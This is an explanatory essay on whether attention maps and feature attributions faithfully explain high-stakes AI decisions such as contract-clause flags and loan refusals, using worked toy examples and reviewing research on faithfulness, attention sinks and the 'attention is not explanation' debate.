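# Attention and feature attributions as explanations of high-stakes AI decisions

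## What does it mean to explain why a model flagged a clause?

A feature attribution scores each part of a model's input to measure how much it contributed to one output. A feature is any part that can receive a score, such as a word or phrase in a contract or the income figure on a loan application. Organisations that use AI to screen contracts or applicants often present these scores as coloured highlights, and offer the highlighted text as the reason the model flagged a clause or refused an applicant. Some highlights come from attention weights, numbers that certain models compute while processing a text. Others come from LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, methods that produce post-hoc explanations, which are explanations for models that weren't designed to provide them.

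Whether the highlights explain the decision depends on what somebody wanted to know, and people use the same "why" for quite different things.

### From text to a flag

A text classifier is a model that sorts passages into categories, such as clauses that need a lawyer's attention and clauses that do not. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model transforms those numbers in stages, combining information from different positions in the text, and produces a score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold that someone has set, the system flags the passage.

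El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a real classifier of this kind. They started with LegalBERT, a language model pretrained on 12 gigabytes of English legal text, and trained it to predict from the facts of a case which of ten human-rights articles the applicant had invoked. The model takes at most 512 tokens, and about 80% of the documents were longer, so the researchers kept only the first 256 and last 256 tokens of those documents. For each article, the classifier computes a weighted sum and maps it to a score between 0 and 1. The researchers tuned a separate threshold for each article because some articles were very rare (one appeared in 41 of 9,000 training cases), and a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have missed nearly all the cases for those articles.

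An explanation of a flag has to account for both the cut and the thresholds. A sentence in the discarded middle had no influence on the score, even if a lawyer would consider it important. A score of 0.3 might lead to a flag for one article but not for another, so explaining the score does not fully explain the flag.

Large language models now do this kind of work too. Anthropic's *Legal*, an add-on for its Claude models, checks a contract clause by clause against a company's negotiation playbook, which sets out the company's standard positions and acceptable ranges. It flags each clause green, yellow or red, and Anthropic tells users that licensed attorneys should review everything.

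### A clause in three phrases

An invented example is small enough to check by hand. A company's classifier reads this clause: "The supplier accepts no liability for any loss whatsoever, save as required by law." It has three phrases that matter here. Phrase A is "accepts no liability", phrase B is "for any loss whatsoever", and phrase C is "save as required by law". The model gives these scores, depending on which phrases are present:

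| Phrases present | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | no flag |
| A | 0.50 | flag |
| B | 0.20 | no flag |
| C | 0.10 | no flag |
| A and B | 0.90 | flag |
| A and C | 0.30 | no flag |
| B and C | 0.20 | no flag |
| A, B and C | 0.60 | flag |

The full clause scores 0.60, so the system flags it. Real models don't come with a table like this, because a text with 30 phrases has more than a billion combinations and nobody runs the model on all of them.

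The phrases interact. A alone raises the score by 0.40 and B alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.80. C changes the score only when A is present, lowering it from 0.50 to 0.30 without B and from 0.90 to 0.60 with B. This is roughly how a carve-out should behave, since it has nothing to soften without an exclusion of liability.

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks why a model flagged a clause may want to know which inputs influenced the output, how the model combined them, what change would reverse the result, or whether the flag is correct under the company's contract policy or the law.

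Influence is the easiest to measure, by removing one phrase at a time and seeing how the score changes. The score falls by 0.40 without A and by 0.30 without B, and rises by 0.30 without C. So A and B counted towards the flag and C counted against it, and 0.40, 0.30 and −0.30 are already a crude attribution. Other methods would give other numbers for the same clause. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives a credit example. An imaginary lender starts from a base risk score of 0.4, adds 0.2 for low income and 0.3 for two recent defaults, subtracts 0.1 for a stable job, for a total of 0.8, and refuses the applicant.

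The three numbers do not determine how the model combined the phrases. Nobody could work out from 0.40, 0.30 and −0.30 that A and B reinforce each other, or that C has no effect without A. The table shows the actual rule, which is that the system flags a clause if it contains A and either contains B or lacks C.

A supplier who wants the clause to pass needs to know which deletions would remove the flag. Deleting A or B is enough, but deleting only C does not remove the flag. If the supplier deletes both B and C, phrase A alone scores 0.50 and the flag comes back. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of features whose removal changes the decision, where removing only part of the set would not. By that definition, the flag has two counterfactual explanations, A by itself and B by itself.

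Fernández-Loría and colleagues also show why an attribution cannot replace that kind of answer. In their example, a system has three yes-or-no features, x, y and z, and acts when the score x + y + 10xz + 10yz is at least 1. With all three present the score is 22, and SHAP assigns the largest share, 10, to z and 6 each to x and y. Yet z never changes the decision, because the score is already at least 1 without z if x or y is present, and z adds nothing if neither is.

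Attributing the decision itself instead of the score does not solve the problem, because systems that behave differently can still get the same weights. In this system x and y then get 0.5 each and z gets 0, which looks right, but a system that acts only when x and y are both present gets the same weights. Reversing the decision takes the removal of both x and y in the original system, but of only one of them in the other. This pair is enough to show that the weights alone don't determine what would reverse a decision. These are toy cases, so we can't tell from them how often real attributions mislead in this way (the paper goes on to three case studies with business data). Fernández-Loría and colleagues fairly add that they are not faulting the methods, since their designers never meant them to explain system decisions.

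The table does not help us judge correctness. A company might accept broad exclusions from some suppliers and refuse them from others, and we would need its policy to know which applies. The law can require even more information. In *Unfair contract terms* (2026), the CMA, the UK's competition and consumer regulator, says that judging whether a term in a consumer contract is fair requires considering the subject matter, the circumstances when the parties agreed the term, all the other terms, and any other contract on which the term depends. Context can make a term that looks fair unfair, and another term can soften one that looks harsh. A model given only one clause lacks most of this information.

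The invented model takes 0.30 off the score for phrase C, which looks like a mistake if the contract is with a consumer. Two law firms commented on the draft that preceded the guidance. Harbottle & Lewis' *Unfair contract terms in consumer contracts* warns businesses that excluding liability "so far as the law permits" will not rescue an unfair clause, and Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that broad disclaimers of this type may themselves be unfair. An attribution can reveal the mistake by showing a negative score for C, but someone who knows the law has to recognise it as a mistake.

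So an attribution directly addresses, at most, the question of which inputs influenced the output. Even there it may get the answer wrong.

### Faithful, plausible, justified

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions of faithfulness and plausibility that most later work uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other.

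Suppose a tool highlights phrase C as the reason for the flag, although C lowered the model's score. The explanation is false, but a consumer lawyer who has read the regulator's guidance may well find it plausible, because wording like C does attract suspicion. A faithful attribution would give C a negative value, and the same lawyer might think the tool was broken.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a real example of this, from a 2018 experiment on saliency maps, which are attributions over the pixels of an image. The experimenters trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels, so it could do no better than guess. Many of the methods still produced sensible-looking maps, with the outline of a zero clearly visible. These looked much like the maps for a properly trained network, so a person looking at them would have had no reason to doubt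 them.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also distrust tests of whether explanations help users make better decisions. A tool could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights explained how the model worked.

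Written explanations have the same problem, perhaps worse. A component trained to imitate reasons that people wrote will produce convincing reasons, but nothing in that training ties them to the model's decision. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about large language models that explain their own answers, because their training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. It gives the example of a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it and chooses the wrong treatment.

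Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no one will find a perfectly faithful one. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. They cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests with different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

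A justification, unlike an explanation, gives reasons why a decision is correct under a rule or standard, whatever caused the model's output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) separates the question of how a system arrived at its prediction from the question of why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. For the clause, "phrases A and B raised the score" is an explanation. "Our policy forbids suppliers to exclude all liability, and this clause does so" is a justification, and it would be just as good if a coin toss had produced the flag. Some commercial tools already supply material for justifications. Anthropic describes one use of *Claude for legal teams* in which the output shows the contract's wording beside the company's own position so that a lawyer can compare them.

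In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, fully open algorithm for managing a queue for donor organs. It weighs all the proper medical and social factors, then cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can fully understand how this algorithm works, and understanding it destroys their trust in it.

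They go further and argue that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it, much as they trust paracetamol without a full explanation of how it works. This seems more persuasive for a lending policy as a whole than for a single refusal. Defending the policy doesn't address the complaint of an applicant whose file records the wrong income. Somebody has to know that income affected the score to see that the error mattered.

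In practice, people blur the line between explaining a decision and justifying it. Clinicians in a survey that Chaszczewicz cites saw explainability as a way to justify their decisions. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that feature contributions do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification, and it treats who approved a decision as a separate thing to explain. In law, the causes of a model's output can differ greatly from the reasons for a ruling. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, found almost no correlation between a model's attributions and the facts that courts had relied on.

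### What is at stake, and who is asking

A decision is high-stakes, roughly, if it can seriously harm someone's life or livelihood. Tajouri and colleagues include access to social benefits, credit and medical diagnosis as examples. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, add insurance quotes and the filtering of job applicants' CVs. Legal decisions are also high-stakes. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case of all. In many of these settings the software only recommends and a person decides, but the consequences are no smaller. The consequences of a contract flag are milder. A needless flag takes up a few minutes of a lawyer's time, though a missed one could leave a company to carry a large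 loss alone.

People who ask for explanations want them for different reasons. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes the main groups. The person affected by a decision wants to contest it or find out how to get a better one. The reviewer, such as the lawyer or loan officer who receives the model's output, has to decide whether to rely on it in that case. A validator checks the model for faults on the organisation's behalf and decides whether it is fit for use. A regulator audits the model against the law.

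Liao and Varshney's team used interviews with 20 designers to collect more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems, then sorted the questions into nine types. They match feature scores to the question "why this prediction?" and counterfactual explanations to the question "how do I get a different prediction?" Other types concern the model's accuracy, its training data and how its output should be used, and an attribution for a single case contains no information about these.

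Tajouri and colleagues give examples of how to explain a refused loan to three different readers. The applicant learns that another 100 euros of monthly income would have secured the loan. The auditor learns which regulatory limit the application breached. The developer gets the feature contributions and a warning that the model makes too many errors on applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes. The other two explanations omit this warning, though an applicant in that group would surely want to know about it.

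## What does an attention map show?

Attention weights are the easiest source of highlights because the model already computes them. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of information one position in the text receives from another. Colouring words by these weights is also the most popular way to interpret a model's decisions, as Abnar and Zuidema noted in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020).

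### One attention step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the type of model that includes LegalBERT and today's large language models. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. At an attention step, it uses each vector to compute three more, called the query, the key and the value. The queries and keys determine which positions the model takes information from, and the values contain that information.

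To update one position, the model compares its query with the key of every position. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, which gives a high total if they are similar. It divides each total by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors (64 in the original transformer), to keep the totals from growing too large. A function called softmax then turns the results into weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each result and divides by the sum, so that all the weights are positive and add up to 1. Finally, the model multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them together. For all positions at once, the formula is:

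Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. An attention map is the table of weights the softmax produces. It leaves out V, so it shows how much weight each position got but not what the model took from that position.

Suppose the clause classifier has a single attention step, which mixes three tokens (the full stop, "no" and "save") into the position that produces the score. Their scaled similarities are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing by their sum, 10, gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The flag depends on how far each value vector points in the decision direction, the direction that raises the score.

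| Token | Weight | Value along the decision direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| "no" | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| "save" | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |

The contributions add up to 0.3. A highlight based on the weights would colour the full stop most strongly, although it contributes nothing. It would also shade "save" in the same colour as "no", only lighter, although "save" lowers the score.

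Weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 would give contributions of 0, 0.8 and −0.5, which also add up to 0.3. The full stop could have any weight between 0 and 0.85 if the other two changed to match, so nobody could work out the map from the output.

Real value vectors contain many numbers, which makes it harder for two maps to give the same result. But Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this still happens in long texts. With n tokens and value vectors of length d, the weights for one position can vary in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. That is one direction in the example, which has three tokens and values of length 1, and 447 in a text of 512 tokens with vectors of length 64. With vectors of that length, the full output vector normally determines the weights for a clause of fewer than 64 tokens. The final score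 generally does not, because it is a single number.

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out a gap in Brunner and colleagues' proof. It didn't require that some set of queries and keys could produce the alternative weights. Adding this condition leaves fewer alternative maps than Brunner and colleagues had thought, but the weights are still not always unique.

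One response is to remove the part of the map that makes no difference to the output. Brunner and colleagues do this with what they call effective attention. For both maps in the example it gives 0, 0.12 and −0.06, which are no longer shares of anything. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, changed the calculation so that the weights still add up to 1, and they defend the result as a causal explanation. They found that replacing one of these cleaned maps with another changed the model's predictions, as it should if the maps matter. Their method gives 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34 for both maps in the example, so it does pick out a single answer. But the full stop still gets a third of the weight and still contributes nothing. (They also argue that the cleaned weights can never be negative, which isn't right. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 with values of −1, 0 and 1 become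 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09.)

### Why a transformer has no single map

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention steps in parallel, and the layers run one after another. The parallel steps are called heads, and each has its own queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each of six layers. BERT-base, a language model used in much of this research, has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so it produces 144 maps for every text, or almost 38 million weights for a text of 512 tokens. Software that displays one set of highlights has to pick a head or combine heads, and a different choice could highlight different words.

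Information can also bypass attention. A residual connection adds each position's input vector to the result of the attention step, so a word can affect the output through its own position even if every head gives it almost no weight. A feedforward network then transforms each position separately, and the attention weights don't reflect that either.

By the later layers, the vector at each position represents more than the word originally there. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much each input word contributed to the vector at its own position in BERT. The median was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. If a late layer puts a weight of 0.7 on the position of "liability", much of the information it takes from there may have come from "no" or "whatsoever". A simple learned transformation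 could still identify the original word from the last layer's vector 93% of the time, so there is some basis for labelling each position with its original word, although the vector also contains information from other words.

### Repairs and what they assume

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace weights back to the original words. Both average the heads in each layer, then allow for the residual connection by assuming that half of each position's information stays where it is. Attention rollout treats the adjusted weights as proportions, multiplies them along every path from an input word to the output, and adds the results. Suppose the second layer gives the full stop's position a weight of 0.7, and the first layer gives "no" a weight of 0.8 at that position. Halving these weights gives 0.35 and 0.4, so this path adds 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 to the score for "no". Attention flow treats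 the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow through the whole network. A single path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, which here has a capacity of 0.35.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They ranked words by how much the probability of the right answer changed when each was replaced with a blank, then compared this ranking with the attention scores. At the last layer, the average rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This large improvement didn't carry over to a larger sentiment classifier, where the correlations with a different measure of importance were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that both methods favour early words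 in models that generate text from left to right, unless someone corrects for it, because every later position can draw on the early ones. Most large language models generate text this way.

Neither method uses the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, included them by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. They ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that punctuation and the special tokens marking the start and end of passages had large weights but short vectors, so they contributed little. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words through their vectors rather than their weights, since a word's rarity correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector and only 0.06 with its attention weight. The method assumes that longer vectors matter more. This is reasonable for a head's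 output, but a long vector may point in a direction that does not affect the decision. Length is also never negative, so the method cannot distinguish words that support a decision from words that oppose it.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) introduces a method that gives a separate map for each category the model could choose, such as flagging a clause or not flagging it. Rollout gives the same map for both. The method passes the score for one category back through the layers and divides it up at each step, so that every attention weight gets a relevance score. It multiplies each relevance score by the weight's gradient, which measures how fast the category's score changes as that weight changes slightly. It then sets negative results to zero, averages across the heads and combines the layers much as rollout does.

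In their main tests, which used images, they masked the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the model's accuracy fell. Average accuracy was about 17% with their ranking, 20% with rollout and 24% with raw attention (lower is better). Their test on text compared highlights with passages that people had marked in film reviews, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

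The three-token example is simple enough that we can use it to compare these repairs. The gradient of the score with respect to each weight is the token's value. I have left out the relevance step.

| Method | Full stop | "no" | "save" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rollout over one layer | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Weight × vector length | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Weight × gradient, negatives set to zero | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
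| Actual contribution | 0 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

Rollout still ranks the full stop highest. Using vector lengths removes it but makes "save" look like a reason for the flag. The gradient version leaves out "save", so a reviewer would need the map for "no flag" to find it. This matters in contracts, where a carve-out is often exactly what a lawyer wants to check.

### Attention sinks

In many transformers, large attention weights go to the first token, punctuation or special tokens, whatever the text means. These tokens are called attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

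A common explanation is that the softmax makes the weights add up to 1, even if a head has nothing useful to collect from the text. The head can learn to put most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so that it adds almost nothing, as with the 0.7 × 0 in the example. Experiments that change the softmax support this explanation. Adding 1 to the denominator, which lets the weights total less than 1, cut the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3% in one experiment.

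The first position in a text can receive a large share of the attention, a pattern called an attention sink, and the word there may have little to do with it. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) altered parts of GPT-2, a small language model, while it processed 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code (*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*). Normally, the first position received 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a text. Erasing the first token's identity left this figure unchanged, but replacing its position signal with the second token's cut the figure to under 2%. They caution that other models have sinks despite lacking parts of this mechanism, so sinks must form in several ways.

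*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces sinks in newer models to one layer, where some numbers in the first token's vector suddenly grow hundreds of times larger. The sink appears in the next layer. From then on, the first token's vector is nearly the same for any input, even in Qwen3-4B, which adds no special start token. For a clause that begins "The supplier", a raw attention map from such a model could highlight "The" most brightly, and it would do the same with the first token of almost any other clause.

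Developers can delete the sinks and rescale the remaining weights. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) did this for a translation model in which 83% to 91% of the attention from the translation to the source text fell on punctuation, language tags and other special tokens. This revealed differences between languages that the sinks had hidden. In the three-token example, deleting the full stop leaves weights of 0.67 for "no" and 0.33 for "save". The map looks much more sensible, but "save" still appears to support the flag.

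Deleting sinks from an attention map is safe only if they are empty, and researchers disagree about whether they are. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two competing views. One is that a sink is a null position for heads with nothing to collect. The other is that the model stores information there for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work that supports the second view by finding that sinks hold information about the input as a whole. If so, a map without sinks may omit part of how the text affected the decision.

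Some newer models have built-in remedies for attention sinks, such as gates that let a head output nothing, or an artificial sink to absorb spare attention. These don't always work completely. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained the main sink in some heads even after an artificial sink was added, so the final design leaves the artificial sink out. Two models can give very different maps for the same clause because their developers dealt with sinks differently.

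### Who can see the weights

A company can record attention weights if it runs an open model on its own machines, but usually not if it sends text to a closed model on a provider's servers through an API. These services typically return the generated text, and sometimes probabilities for the output tokens, but not the model's internal numbers. The company then can't use the repairs either, since they all require the attention weights and some also need value vectors or gradients. Asking the model which words it attended to doesn't help, because its reply is generated text, not a record of the attention weights.

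The remaining option is to change the input and see how the output changes. Chefer and colleagues note that these methods need no access to the inside of a model but take a lot of computation. They also note that it is unclear how to apply them correctly to text, where a word can't be changed by a small amount.

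## Do attention weights tell us why a model decided?

In the three-token example, the full stop had the largest weight and contributed nothing. Only experiments can show how often that happens in trained models. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The networks in these studies usually read in both directions, so the vector at each word also reflects the words before and after it. A single attention step then averages the vectors, and the model classifies the average. Each text therefore has only one attention map, which makes the question easier to study than in a transformer with 144 maps.

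### Comparing the weights with other measures

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks of this kind to classify film reviews, news stories, tweets and hospital notes, answer questions about a passage, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

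They compared the weights with leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time (as with phrases A, B and C in the clause), and with the gradient of the output with respect to the input for each word. To compare rankings they used Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the three-token example, the attention weights rank the full stop first, then "no", then "save". The sizes of the actual contributions rank "no" first, then "save", then the full stop. Only one of the three pairs, "no" and "save", is in the same order in both rankings, so tau is 1/3 − 2/3, or −0.33.

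For the recurrent networks, mean tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. Agreement with gradients was much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention step. This suggests that much of the disagreement in the recurrent networks comes from mixing information between words before that step.

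Neither measure is perfect. If a clause excluded liability twice in the same words, removing one copy might change nothing, and leave-one-out would then score both copies at zero. Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, and a score already close to 1 hardly moves, so the words that raised it can have tiny gradients. Jain and Wallace also held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients, which leaves out any effect a word has by changing the weights. They say that neither measure is the ground truth. Tau also has a weakness, because it counts every pair of words. In a 2,000-word hospital note, most pairs consist of words that hardly matter, and their order is mostly noise.

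Noise probably doesn't explain the whole result. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, and the simpler model scored well on the same measure. Jain and Wallace concede that attention may still agree with the other measures about the top few words, which are the ones a highlight shows.

### Changing the weights

To test whether different attention weights would change a model's predictions, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and left the rest of the model alone. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). Shuffling often changed the output little, even when one word had a very large weight, and the search often found weights that had almost nothing in common with the originals. In one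 negative film review, the model's attention was mostly on "waste". An alternative set of weights put it on "was", and the score was 0.01 in both cases.

Hospital notes about diabetes were an exception. When the model had detected the disease, shuffling the attention weights changed its prediction a lot, probably because a few words in the note are enough to identify the disease. A contract classifier that looks for one specific phrase might behave the same way.

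Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, leaving aside the earlier layers and asking only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter at the attention step itself. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model chose a different category. Then they did the same with a weight picked at random. The table gives the percentage of texts with each result, for a recurrent model whose last attention step assigns weights to whole sentences.

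| Which removal changed the decision | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the highest weight | 8.7 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Only the random weight | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Each of them | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 89.6 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

The weights clearly contain some information, since removing the highest one changed the decision far more often than removing a random one. But in at least 84% of texts neither removal changed the decision, even though the model typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread out. For example, several sentences might each be enough to show that a question is about sport. In that case the top sentence can matter even though others could replace it, so the large "neither" row is weaker evidence against attention than it looks.

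Their other test avoids this problem. They removed weights one at a time, highest first, until the decision changed, then repeated the process in the order given by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. If the gradient order needs fewer removals, the attention order ranks something important too low. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention step, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better, which fits what Jain and Wallace found with their simpler model.

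### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but challenged their alternative weights. They argued that a model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that computation and chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights.

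Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false, or in their words, "existence does not entail exclusivity". Many sets of weights can produce the same score, as in the three-token example, and the average film review in the data has 179 words to weight.

Whether attention weights explain a decision depends on what "explanation" means. Several plausible explanations can be acceptable at once, but someone who wants a faithful one has reason to worry if very different attention maps fit equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that testing for such maps makes sense for that purpose. An organisation that shows a refused applicant highlights as the reason for the refusal is claiming that they are a faithful explanation.

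Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on the tasks with two categories. In the simplest, they made all the weights equal and retrained the model to see whether it needed attention. They scored the models with F1, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases and has a maximum of 1. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for one set of news stories, but from 0.775 to 0.706 for the diabetes notes. When a model does equally well without attention, its weights can't explain much, so shuffling them is a poor test of whether attention explains decisions. They therefore dropped both news tasks.

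Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The attention maps stayed fairly similar on short film-review sentences but varied a great deal on notes from patients without diabetes. The very different maps that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are therefore weaker evidence against attention as an explanation. But the variation is also a problem for attention, because even if each map is faithful to its own model, an organisation that retrained its classifier could end up showing different reasons for the same kind of decision.

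For the third test they copied the recurrent network's weights into a simple model that sees each word in isolation, froze them, and trained the rest of the simple model around them. The fourth was the most direct answer to their own objection. They trained a complete new network to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention as far from the original's as possible. Its training score was the difference in predictions minus λ times the difference in attention, where a larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to change. They also used the maps from this imitator as frozen weights in the simple model, with these F1 results:

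| Weights in the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide in three of the four tasks, and the imitator's were usually poor. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter for the task. That seems right, but it is not evidence that those words caused the original model's output. If a lawyer marked the important words in a contract, those marks would probably make good frozen weights too, though they played no part in the model's decision.

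The imitators are stronger evidence against attention as an explanation than the paper's title suggests. An imitator for long film reviews had attention maps that differed from the original's by 0.615, on a scale with a maximum of 0.693, yet its F1 was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. So a trained network can reach the same verdicts with very different maps. This was harder for diabetes, where a difference of 0.409 did not lower F1 but one of 0.646 cut it to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate, but they confirm that different maps exist for some tasks and warn researchers against treating attention as the one true account. The result may not extend beyond classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method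 failed to produce different maps for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### What the alternative maps prove

The model computed its output with the original attention weights, and the fact that other weights would produce the same output doesn't show that the originals played no part. It does undermine the stronger claim that the model classified the film review as negative because its attention was on "waste", since the classification would have been the same with its attention on "was".

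Tutek and Šnajder (2020) explain in *Staying True to Your Word* why the verdict can survive such a change. In these networks the final score, before its conversion to a probability, is the attention-weighted average of the scores that each position would produce alone. Suppose a recurrent version of the clause classifier gives 0.58 at the full stop, 0.62 at "no" and 0.60 at "save". Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 produce 0.59, and any other weights would also produce a score between 0.58 and 0.62. The network has effectively decided before the attention step, so the attention map explains almost nothing about the verdict.

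They found something close to this in real networks. On news stories that the model classified correctly, a single position gave the right category an average probability of 0.89, regardless of the word there. They then trained networks with a penalty that kept each position's vector close to the vector of its own word, which lowered the average to 0.62. On long film reviews, the penalty lowered F1 by only about a point, from 88.3 to 87.1 out of 100, but shuffling the attention weights then reduced it by 43 points instead of 13.

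The penalty makes the attention weights affect the output, but it does not make them equal to the words' contributions. Tutek and Šnajder say that their method is not sufficient for high-stakes use. In preliminary tests with deeper networks, shuffling the attention weights of an ordinary three-layer model had no effect on one task.

### Attempts to train better attention

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, also tried to reduce the effect of mixing. Their models learn a score for each word in the vocabulary that doesn't depend on context, so "liability" would have the same score in every clause. The models then multiply each word's attention-weighted vector by its score. To test the result, they removed words from the top of each ranking until the decision changed.

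The improvement was small for raw attention weights. With one common type of attention, the average share of words they had to remove to change a decision fell from 44% to 39%, and removing only the top word changed fewer decisions than before. When they multiplied each weight by its gradient, the share fell from 32% to 17%. In long hospital notes, that meant removing about 44 words instead of 220. They also added an attention step on top of BERT, where the share fell from 52% to 29% with gradients, but they left BERT's own attention heads for later work. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the gradient, which a plain attention map doesn't include. Both this method and the penalty require training a new model, so they can't explain decisions an existing model has already made.

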